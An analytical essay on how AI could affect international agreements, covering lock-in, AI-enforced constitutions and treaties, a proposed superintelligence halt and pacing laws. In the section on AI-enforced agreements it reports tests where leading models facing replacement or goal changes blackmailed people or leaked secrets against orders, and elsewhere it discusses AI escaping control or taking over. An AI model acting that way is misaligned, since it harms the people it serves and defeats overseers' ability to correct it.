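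People also change their behaviour once a rule exists. Romano compares financial regulation with airport security, where a ban on one weapon makes an attack with a different one more likely. Banks respond to capital rules by inventing products that regulators did not anticipate, and data on how banks behaved under the old rules may not show what they will invent next. Simulation is therefore more useful for rejecting bad draft rules than for certifying good ones. If simulated fishers find a way round the rule, real fishers probably will too, but they may also find ways that the simulation missed.

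### Errors that need time

The drug diethylstilbestrol (DES) shows the difference between errors that people can find by thinking and errors that they have to wait for. From the 1940s, doctors gave DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1953, a trial in Chicago with about 1,600 women found that it did not work, but many doctors kept prescribing it. When Yvonne Brackbill and Heinz Berendes reanalysed the trial in 1978, they found that the drug had increased miscarriages and premature births. The evidence had been in the trial data for 25 years, and AI could now find it in minutes.

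The drug's best-known harm took longer to appear. In 1971 doctors in Boston linked it to a rare cancer in young women, mostly in their late teens or early twenties, whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. An AI could not have found these cancers by analysing the 1953 trial, because they had not yet developed. It might have predicted the danger from biology or animal tests, but doctors would have had to act on that prediction before any cases had appeared.

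AI can shorten some waits by measuring more precisely. Suppose a minimum catch size makes fish a little smaller every year, and researchers survey them annually. If the random error in each survey is *σ*, the time *T* that they need to tell a steady decline from chance grows roughly as

*T* ∝ *σ*^(2/3).

If the wait is 20 years with present surveys, halving the random error would cut it to about 13 years, and reducing the error to a quarter would cut it to about 8. AI that measured every fish on every boat might reduce the error that much. But it couldn't remove natural variation from year to year, and knowing that fish are shrinking isn't enough to tell whether the rule is to blame. AI shortened the time to reach agreement far more in the fishing scenario, from ten years to a month.

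Climate research has the same limit. ACE2, an AI model of the atmosphere, can simulate about 1,500 years of weather in a day, but it learned from records that begin in 1940, and researchers can check its results against only a few decades of real weather.

### A century in a decade

AI may also make rules go out of date sooner. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. On the trends of early 2025, the number of AI systems of a given ability that the world could run was growing about 25-fold a year, because each system needed less computing power and more was available. Total research effort would therefore grow far faster than it ever has once AI does as much research as people do.

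MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this progress to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, and fields that need slow experiments would speed up less. Human decisions would speed up least, because people cannot think ten times faster and many institutions have fixed timetables. To illustrate the pressure, they imagine the last century running at ten times its real speed, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that institutions could no longer rely on learning by trial and error over a human lifetime.

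The Basel rules treated mortgages as fairly safe. This was reasonable in 1988 but dangerous by about 2005, because lenders had since invented new products. If lenders had invented them ten times faster, the rule would have gone out of date in under two years. But the committee took about three years to agree on a replacement after the financial crisis began, and countries took many more to carry it out.

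Faster technology would also provide better instruments and advice, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly. Their argument depends on AI replacing human researchers across most fields, including those that build and test physical things. But even a much smaller acceleration would cause problems if governments revised their rules no faster than they do now.

The order in which AI tools arrive could matter as much as their quality. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) argues that speeding up a useful tool by even a few months can be important if it then arrives before the danger it guards against. For treaties, this would mean having AI that is good at finding flaws before AI that is good at getting countries to sign. The paper also suggests collecting examples of past mistakes to train AI that helps people avoid new ones.

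### Moral errors

It is harder to say what counts as finding a moral error. A change of opinion isn't enough, since people can change their minds for the worse. But people can be wrong by their own standards even if no moral truths exist independently of what people think, and there are several ways to discover such errors.

People sometimes find an error in a shared rule by discovering that the moral view behind it rests on a false belief about the world. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors thought that newborns hardly felt pain. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a trial in which premature babies who received a strong painkiller during surgery had weaker stress reactions and fewer complications than those who did not. Most people could accept that the practice was wrong without changing their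 values.

Fish may be a similar case. In 2003 Lynne Sneddon and colleagues injected acid or bee venom into the lips of trout. The fish rocked from side to side and took much longer than other trout to start eating again, and those injected with acid rubbed their lips on the gravel. Critics reply that fish lack the parts of the brain that produce conscious pain in people. If governments have agreed to disregard fish suffering because they think fish feel nothing, further research might show that they are mistaken. But no experiment on fish could settle the matter if governments think the suffering would not count even if fish felt pain.

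People can also find moral errors by checking whether their principles fit together. In an essay written in about 1785, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham went through the reasons people gave for punishing sex between men, which was then a capital crime in England. He found that none of them identified a harm that would justify punishment. Bentham needed only argument to find the error, but he never published the essay, and he had good reason to fear what would happen to him if he did. England executed men for this crime until 1835 and did not legalise sex between men until 1967.

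AI could do much of this checking, and nobody can imprison it or ruin its reputation. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that AI for philosophy will help humanity avoid subtle but catastrophic moral errors. They also warn against locking in choices before people are wise enough to make them well.

A model that has learned from present opinion can still find fault with it. Its training text includes minority views, and most majorities hold principles that conflict with some of their practices. In 1688, when most governments allowed slavery, Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against it by appealing to the Golden Rule, which slave owners also claimed to accept. A model trained on the writing of that time could have used their argument. But if its developers had then tuned it to give answers that most readers rated highly, it would probably have learned to treat the Quakers as eccentrics.

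Researchers could test this with language models trained on historical text. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues trained one on each of the past nine centuries for *ProgressGym* (2024), a project to study how AI could keep up with moral change. Researchers could ask the eighteenth-century model to list the worst moral errors of its day. Naming slavery would not be enough, because a model that condemned every common practice would name it too. They would also have to count false alarms, which they would judge by today's opinions, and those may be wrong as well.

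AI might also weaken one of the ways people have discovered moral errors. Former slaves such as Frederick Douglass helped change opinion by describing what slavery had done to them. If some AI systems turn out to be capable of suffering, their testimony would be much harder to trust. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that companies may make some systems act as if they have feelings, whether or not they do, because customers like it. Companies also have a reason to train AI to deny that it is conscious, or to say that it prefers to serve, because a product that might have rights is inconvenient to own. The same company could produce both false complaints and false denials, and the public would have no easy way to recognise either.

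## How an agreement becomes hard to undo

France stayed on the gold standard for years after evidence against it was available. The ozone treaty also left HFCs unlimited for years despite evidence against doing so. If biologists now proved that the minimum catch size is making the fish smaller, the fishing nations would still have to change the treaty, and some might not want to.

### What lock-in means

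*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the usual definition of lock-in. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can.) A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. MacAskill quotes this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and calls it the best he knows. In global value lock-in, all powerful actors end up with values from a much smaller set than they might have adopted, and are very unlikely ever to adopt values outside it.

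A locked-in world can still change, but it has fewer options. Before the fishing treaty, governments might have chosen a minimum size, a maximum size, a rule that protects both the smallest and the largest fish, or a closed season. Suppose that thirty years later only a minimum size has any chance of lasting. Officials may still move it from 44 to 48 centimetres and back again, but the options that would have protected the big fish are gone.

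Lock-in can happen even when change is still possible. MacAskill wants the term to cover cases where rulers could change their society whenever they liked but never will. He also sees no sharp line between lock-in and the milder ways early events shape later ones, so it makes more sense to ask how much an agreement narrows the future than whether it has locked something in.

### Ordinary entrenchment

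Agreements were hard to undo long before AI. Some let particular parties block changes. In 1945 the UN Charter gave five countries permanent seats on the Security Council, and no amendment can take effect unless all five ratify it. The UN now has almost four times as many members as it did in 1945, but there are still five permanent seats, and India, the world's most populous country, doesn't have one.

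Change also becomes more expensive as people build things around a rule. In 1955 about 83 per cent of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left, although people in neighbouring countries drove on the right. Parliament later decided to switch, and in 1967 the whole country changed sides in one morning. Choosing the new side took no bargaining. The money went on rebuilding junctions and buying buses with doors on the other side, and easier negotiation would not have reduced that cost. The fishing nations would face similar bills for nets and processing plants.

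People may also lose the skills they would need to manage without the agreement. The European Commission handled Britain's trade negotiations for more than forty years. When Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, it had few experienced trade negotiators and had to recruit some, including New Zealand's former ambassador to the World Trade Organization. Britain could hire such people because other countries still negotiated for themselves, but if every country had given up a skill, there would be nobody to hire.

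Finally, people who grow up under a rule may not realise how it harms them. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly suggested that each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks it saw at the start of its career as normal, and so overlooks declines that take several generations. When Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues later interviewed 108 fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California, the oldest named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest. AI could keep better records of what the sea used to contain, but it could also reinforce whatever people now consider normal if real AI systems create the kind of feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues modelled.

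### How long constitutions and treaties last

Despite these obstacles, most political agreements do not last long. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2006), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, counted 736 national constitutions since 1789. They had lasted 15 years on average, with a median of 8. The average was 32 years in Western Europe, about 12 in Latin America and less than 10 in Africa. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that half last more than 19 years. The earlier median may be lower because it treats the current age of constitutions still in force as their full lifespan.

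Constitutions become only slightly less likely to be replaced as they age. In *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Elkins reports that the yearly risk peaks at about 27 in 1,000 when a constitution is fifteen years old, then falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age fifty. At that rate, a fifty-year-old constitution has a 36 per cent chance of lasting another fifty years.

This turnover is weaker evidence that people correct their mistakes than it appears. In the 2007 version of their paper, Elkins and colleagues find that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions, and they name ambitious leaders as a principal threat. A military coup ended Thailand's 1997 constitution after nine years, even though citizens had helped to write it and many people considered it a model. A successful worldwide agreement might last longer than a national constitution simply because no foreign army could overthrow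 it.

Durability has advantages too. Elkins and colleagues argue that parties, courts and central banks need years to settle into new rules, and that citizens can defend limits on their rulers only if they know what those limits are. Thomas Jefferson mocked people who treated constitutions as too sacred to touch. Long-lived constitutions let one generation restrict the choices of the next, but frequent replacement lets whoever is in power rewrite the rules to suit themselves.

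Most treaties provide some way out. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) covers a random sample of 234 international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. It reports that 70 per cent had withdrawal provisions and 19 per cent had escape clauses, which let a state set aside some obligations in special circumstances. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal provision, escape clause or end date. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) adds that more than half were designed to expire. If a treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, international law generally presumes that a state has no right to leave.

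An end date can prevent today's powers from making their advantages permanent. When coffee-exporting countries negotiated quotas in 1962, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries, whose production was growing fast, wanted flexibility. The two sides settled on an agreement that would expire. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. The permanent members of the Security Council have never had to renegotiate their seats in this way.

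States do withdraw from treaties. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. But the legal right to leave is of little use to a country if leaving would do too much harm to its economy. A government could withdraw from the fishing treaty with a year's notice and then find that the largest buyers refuse its fish.

### Agreements that AI enforces

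Constitutions and treaties depend on people, who die, forget, take bribes or change their minds, but AI might remove that dependence. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill summarises how Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant world power could make a constitution last indefinitely.

1. Developers train an AGI to understand the constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it.
2. The government gives the AGI the means to do so. The AGI might run the country itself, or the government might build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI in unclear cases. The robots would also stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
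3. Engineers store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy it.
4. Later versions may drift as they learn. Officials can reload the original and have it check whether its successors still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution means.

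Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way. Each would also need proof that all of the other's military and police AI followed the treaty. MacAskill thinks both countries might want such treaties, though not necessarily permanent ones, to avoid the losses of war and economic conflict.

The first step assumes that developers can give an AI a precise goal and know that they have succeeded, which they cannot yet do reliably. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how AI could enforce treaties, cites tests in which leading models facing replacement or a change of goals blackmailed people or leaked secrets, often against direct orders. If the original AGI had a subtler flaw that nobody noticed, every stored copy would have it too, and checking later versions against the original would preserve it.

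The original AGI could also become a poor judge. Suppose that a century after the fishing treaty, a company grows fillets from cells in a tank, and officials ask the AGI whether this counts as a catch. Its only information about the past hundred years is what somebody gives it, so whoever writes the briefing has considerable influence over the answer.

Verification is harder still. MacAskill hopes advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, will eventually let each side inspect the other's systems. But inspectors can only examine the systems they know about, and a government might hide others.

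The plan also requires that nobody can defeat the enforcer. This could happen if one country or alliance dominated the world, which MacAskill considers reasonably likely in the decades after AGI. It could also happen if defence became so much easier than attack that several powers could each hold what they had for ever. That still leaves Goldstein and Salib's question of why a broad range of countries would agree to anything so permanent.

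*Treaty-Following AI* makes the more modest proposal that a state's AI agents follow its instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. This might let countries trust one another with fewer intrusive inspections. It might also reassure a country that has fallen behind in AI, because a leading country could make a "nearly irrevocable" promise to share the benefits of its technology.

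Such a treaty could still include ordinary rules for amendment and withdrawal, though the article leaves open how withdrawal should work. It also assumes that a government can halt its agents at any moment, so a state could leave the treaty by switching them off. But if those agents ran its ports, tax office and army, the state would first need to replace them, and it might no longer have people who knew how to do the work.

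Automatic enforcement would also end one of the most common ways to soften a bad rule, which is for officials to stop applying it. England last executed men for having sex with men in 1835. The authorities commuted later death sentences for it until Parliament abolished the penalty in 1861. An AI enforcing the law as written would have continued the executions during those 26 years.

Treaties can change in a similar way because, under international law, what states do in practice affects how the text is interpreted. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, the conduct of AI agents might come to count as evidence of that practice, with "self-stabilizing effects" on how people interpret the treaty. Agents that always followed the current interpretation would keep adding to the evidence for it.

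### Lock-in escape velocity

An agreement that starts out temporary can become permanent. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and the 20 to secure another 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. The leaders may have had no long-term plan, and the point of no return may come well before anyone has the technology to hold power indefinitely.

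Longer and longer periods are not quite enough, because the leaders could lose power in any of them. The table compares a 10 per cent risk in every period with a risk that starts at 10 per cent and halves each period.

| Period | Its length | Total years | Still in power, 10% risk each period | Still in power, risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 years | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 2nd | 20 years | 30 | 81% | 86% |
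| 3rd | 40 years | 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 5th | 160 years | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10th | 5,120 years | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |

If the risk per period stays constant, the leaders will almost certainly fall eventually, though it may take thousands of years. If the risk keeps halving, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. The yearly risk to constitutions falls much more slowly than in either case. Even with a constant risk per period, the yearly risk roughly halves whenever the period doubles, whereas the yearly risk to a constitution falls by only about a quarter between the ages of fifteen and fifty. AI would therefore have to make power secure in a way that nothing has yet.

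MacAskill suggests that an agreement could come to cover more as well as last longer. The whole world might at first commit only to "some minimal moral norms", which could then lead inexorably to deeper lock-in. He does not explain how, but suppose governments agree only to judge policies by their effects on people. Officials use this principle to write fishing rules, developers train AI advisers to apply it, and schools teach it. If a government later wondered whether fish suffering counts, its laws, its AI advisers and its voters' education would all be based on the assumption that it doesn't.

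A temporary agreement can become permanent when it is due to end. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. They did so deliberately, many of them thought it wise, and the treaty still allows withdrawal, so it is not lock-in. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes a series of short, renewable agreements to allow time for reflection, but one reader objected that the series could itself gradually lead to lock-in.

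### If agreeing is cheap, so is renegotiating

Easier coordination should also help people replace bad agreements. If an AI can get 190 governments to sign a treaty in a month, it can presumably get them to sign a different one the next month, which would make lock-in much less of a danger.

This works well when everyone could gain from the change. Suppose the shrinking fish cost countries with small boats £10 billion a year, while countries with large processing plants earn an extra £2 billion under the present rule. The first group could pay the second £3 billion a year to accept a new rule, and both would be better off. AI negotiators could be very good at finding such deals. They could also arrange for everyone to switch at once, as Sweden did, so that no country had to go first.

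It works much less well when many parties hold vetoes. If each of 190 governments independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting new terms, a two-thirds vote would almost certainly succeed, but all 190 would accept only about once in 17,000 attempts. Payments could improve those odds, but they would also give every government a reason to exaggerate what it needed, the hold-out problem that Mailath and Postlewaite analysed.

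Even a single veto holder may refuse a generous offer, because after giving up the veto it could no longer insist on payment. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 2003 that this is one reason bad institutions survive, since people in power cannot bind themselves or their successors to keep such bargains. AI that enforced the payments could solve this, but only by creating another agreement that is hard to undo.

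The people who would gain most from changing an agreement sometimes have nothing to offer in return. Enslaved people could rarely buy their freedom, because nearly everything they produced legally belonged to their owners. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate the owners and paid the enslaved nothing. Future generations and animals are in an even weaker position, since they can't bargain at all.

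Renegotiation can also fail because of how the original agreement is enforced. The parties to an ordinary treaty can end it at any time if they all consent. An AI with the goal of upholding the original text might treat their new agreement as a violation, unless its designers had told it to accept such changes. Easier bargaining helps only if the enforcer puts the parties' current decisions above the original text.

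People also need a reason to reopen talks, and when every country follows the same rule, no government can point to a neighbour that does better under a different one. AI might still detect an error in the rule through better measurements or reasoning, but that evidence would have to persuade governments that had never seen an alternative succeed.

Easier renegotiation helps least when people's values have changed to fit the agreement, because people bargain for what they currently want. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill expects that most future beings will probably be AIs whose preferences someone chose, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If morality advances in the same way, a generation that designed its successors to agree with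 it could stop that progress without any dictator or surveillance, because nobody would ask for different terms, however easy renegotiation became.

MacAskill adds that individuals might make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could choose to become unable to doubt, and others might make their moral views impossible to change to satisfy the people around them. He also expects that rulers could live indefinitely, through medicine or as digital copies. These technologies do not exist, so this part of the argument is much more speculative than the parts about vetoes and enforcement.

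### Doubts about permanence

Some people expect the long-term effects of almost anything we do, short of causing or preventing extinction, to fade, because most of the empires, religions and constitutions that once seemed permanent have gone. MacAskill replies that history could still settle into a lasting state, as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it lands in one slot. Societies have kept changing because rulers die, children reject their parents' values, inventions upset old arrangements and rivals invade. Advanced AI could weaken all of these causes. This is a good reason not to assume that the future will be as changeable as the past, but the roulette comparison can't be used to predict when societies will stop changing.

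He also questions whether extinction is such a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Preventing human extinction would then mostly affect who occupies this part of the universe. Anyone who thinks that matters already believes that events this century can lastingly affect how good the future is, as well as whether there is one.

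Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that immortality produces neither stable values nor control of the world. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, but it changes and "consistently rots". It is also easy to imagine immortals competing without any of them controlling the world. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument needs a single power to take over and impose its values everywhere. In his view, the only scenario offered that could lead to this is a single AI suddenly becoming far more capable than everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

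Hanson's examples are only partly convincing. Firms and nations change largely because their members do, and none of them can bring back its founders to check its decisions, as the AI-enforced constitution is meant to. His point about software is stronger. A stored program stays the same while its environment changes, until it no longer works, and the original AGI could become useless for the same reason. MacAskill's 2025 essay relies less on a takeover, since it adds binding treaties and a lasting balance between several powers. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether values would persist if several AI institutions had conflicting ones. Competition between such institutions is the most plausible way for Hanson to be right.

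MacAskill had suggested limits on how dominant any one country could become, and hoped for a long reflection before humanity took irreversible steps. Hanson's other criticism, which is more relevant to a worldwide agreement, is that any central power strong enough to enforce this could itself lock in values. Competition might make values converge in the long run, but he guesses that they would converge much faster under bodies with the power to regulate competition. In his book, MacAskill acknowledges part of this difficulty as a "lock-in paradox," in which we may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values.

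MacAskill estimates that this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third. Variance measures the spread of possible outcomes in squared distances, so this would narrow the typical spread by about 18 per cent. The reduction could be good if it came from bad futures disappearing. The estimate is his own judgement, not derived from a model or data. It also depends on AGI arriving this century, which he says had a 90 per cent chance on the forecasting site Metaculus. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, but he does not estimate how much would come from agreements people entered freely.

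## Whether to agree now, wait, or agree provisionally

Waiting lets governments learn more before they make an agreement that is hard to undo, but harm can continue in the meantime. Boats go on overfishing while diplomats negotiate, and with some technologies, a few years without rules could do more harm than a flawed treaty.

### The danger of agreeing too late

In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. Moscow rejected the proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. The plan might have failed even if both countries had signed it. Still, disarmament became harder over time because each side had more weapons to give up.

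Bostrom's article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes a more general case for acting early. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million would use it, about 8,000 people would. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and solving global problems. He thinks nobody can reasonably be confident that this is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

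Different national rules help people find errors in fishing policy, but they don't protect against a weapon that one person in a lax country could use on everyone. Bostrom also considers dangers that don't require a madman, such as two states that could each destroy the other by striking first, or millions of people who each do a little damage that adds up, as with carbon emissions.

His argument supports worldwide rules on particular dangerous capabilities, but it gives countries no reason to agree about what makes a life good or whether fish matter morally. He considers constant surveillance of everyone as a remedy for the easy bomb, and acknowledges that it could also keep a bad government in power forever.

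Races can be dangerous even if nobody wants to do harm. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of teams racing to build AI, in which each team can go faster by skimping on safety. More teams and more hostility between them could increase the danger. Better information about one another's progress could also increase it, because a team that sees a rival close behind has more reason to skimp on safety. AI that showed rivals how close the race was, without helping them make binding promises, could therefore make the race more dangerous.

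### A worldwide halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk that people will lose control of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty to stop such a race. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) until it can be built safely, which they think could take decades.

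| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train | Controlled or banned |

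The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the limit allows. The limit would do little without the restrictions on research, because the number of operations needed for a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a permitted training run could produce a model as capable as one that takes about 243 times as many operations today.

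Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, a figure they say many experts accept, is far beyond what regulators tolerate anywhere else. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. MIRI argues that if some countries refused to join, a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could hold them back. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on outsiders, but would not have to enforce it themselves.

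The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would be very hard to undo. It would have no end date. A conference would review it every three years, but only an Executive Council could amend it, and only by consensus. Since the council would begin with the United States and China as its members, either could keep the halt in force even if every other country wanted to end it. A state could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. If it then tried to build superintelligence, members could attack its facilities as a last resort. Scher and colleagues say these conditions for leaving go beyond those they readily found in earlier treaties.

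A mistaken halt would also be hard to recognise. If safe superintelligence is easier to build than MIRI believes, nobody would be allowed to show this by building it, so all the evidence would have to come from weaker systems. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once safety researchers have solved related problems for years and agree on which methods work. Critics who prefer a controlled slowdown would keep building AI up to the most capable systems that people can still control, and use those for safety research. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because the early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may escape control. Trying the critics' plan to settle the disagreement would mean taking the risk in dispute.

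Parts of the draft may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues let people keep using existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. AI companies now use their models to develop the next ones, and the most prominent American proposal is meant to limit this.

### A pause between models

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and measures to pace development more generally. Under the speed limit, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei opposes a complete stop because he thinks it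 is infeasible, would deny people great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has so far promised to wait 14 days, though it may lengthen this, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that this is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models will take AI beyond human control. Waiting 14 days for each would then postpone that by 84 days, and waiting the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone it by 12 to 18 months. Häggström also argues that a company that may be about to destroy the world should delay whether or not its competitors do.

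Others object to who would write the rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford the costs and small ones cannot. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticised Amodei's earlier essay for similar reasons, asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks even the best safety practices Anthropic wants others to copy are "woefully inadequate".

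Other companies seem to agree with much of the plan. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders called the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. The three companies follow one another closely and might all gain from rules that burden smaller rivals, so their judgements are not independent. But they have a lot to lose from a slowdown, which makes their support more credible. Their agreement has changed little so far. VandeHei and Allen point out that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

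### What it is worth to wait

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why an irreversible decision should meet a higher standard than a reversible one. A government that leaves a valley wild can still build there later, but it cannot get the wilderness back once it has built. If it expects to learn more about the valley, keeping the choice open has a value, which economists call option value, that a simple comparison of average benefits leaves out.

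In an example with invented numbers, governments are considering a worldwide rule that would last ten decades. The rule has an 80 per cent chance of being right, which would make it worth +10 a decade, and a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, which would make it worth −10 a decade. The governments can agree now, wait, or agree provisionally.

1. They can adopt it permanently. On average this is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = **60**.
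2. They can wait a decade, learn whether the rule is right, and adopt it only if it is. They get 0.8 × 90 = 72 from the remaining nine decades, minus *L*, the loss from having no agreement in the meantime. This is worth **72 − *L***.
3. They can adopt it now and review it after a decade. The first decade is worth 6 on average. A good rule then continues, which adds 72. A bad rule survives the review with probability *f*, which subtracts 0.2 × 90 × *f*. This is worth **78 − 18*f***.

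Waiting is better than permanent adoption if *L* is less than 12. Adopting with a review is better than permanent adoption if the review has any chance of catching a bad rule. Whether waiting is better than adopting with a review depends on both *L* and that chance.

| Loss from waiting (*L*) | Value of waiting | Adopting with a review is better if the chance that a bad rule survives (*f*) is below |
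|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 33% |
| 3 | 69 | 50% |
| 6 | 66 | 67% |
| 12 | 60 | 100% |

If the lack of a rule does no harm in the meantime, governments should wait unless their reviews catch bad rules at least two thirds of the time. If it does great harm, they shouldn't wait, even if their reviews are poor. *L* includes everything that might go wrong without a rule, so *L* could be far larger than 12 for a danger like an arms race.

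The example also assumes that governments learn the truth while they wait. They would learn very little about the fishing rule without trying it on any coast. If they learn nothing and then adopt the rule permanently, waiting is worth only 54 − *L*, which is worse than adopting it permanently at the start. Even if *L* is zero, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of learning the truth is more than one in three. Governments could try the rule on a few coasts first, which would provide most of the information while exposing few people to a mistake.

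The date of the review matters too. If the flaw takes two decades to show, a review after one decade will probably miss it. If the first review misses every bad rule, adopting with a review is worth 60, the same as permanent adoption. Adopting with a review after two decades is worth 76 − 16*f*, where *f* is the share of bad rules the review misses, so it is worth 72.8 if the review misses one in five.

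Reviews can also end good rules. If a good rule has a probability *g* of lapsing, the value of adopting with a review falls to 78 − 18*f* − 72*g*. In this example, a given chance of ending a good rule lowers the value four times as much as the same chance of keeping a bad one, because the rule is four times as likely to be good. Adopting with a review that misses a fifth of bad rules and drops a quarter of good ones is worth 56.4, less than adopting with no review.

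The best argument for the unlimited duration of MIRI's draft is that, if MIRI is right about the danger, a halt that expired because of a deadlocked vote could lead to extinction, while one that lasted a few years too long would be harmful but survivable. The same reasoning favours an automatic end date for rules that would do little harm by lapsing, such as a minimum catch size for fish.

### Whether reviews catch mistakes

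Sunset clauses, which give laws an end date, have a mixed record. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. By 1990 about a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs, largely because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its system and gave it a permanent staff. Agencies there close unless the legislature renews them, usually every 12 years, and the state has abolished roughly 40 this way.

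An end date forces legislators to vote, but it doesn't ensure that they know what they are voting on. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two. The government was using one of those two to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, which most people learned only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. The leak led Congress to end the bulk collection in 2015, which it had not done at several earlier deadlines.

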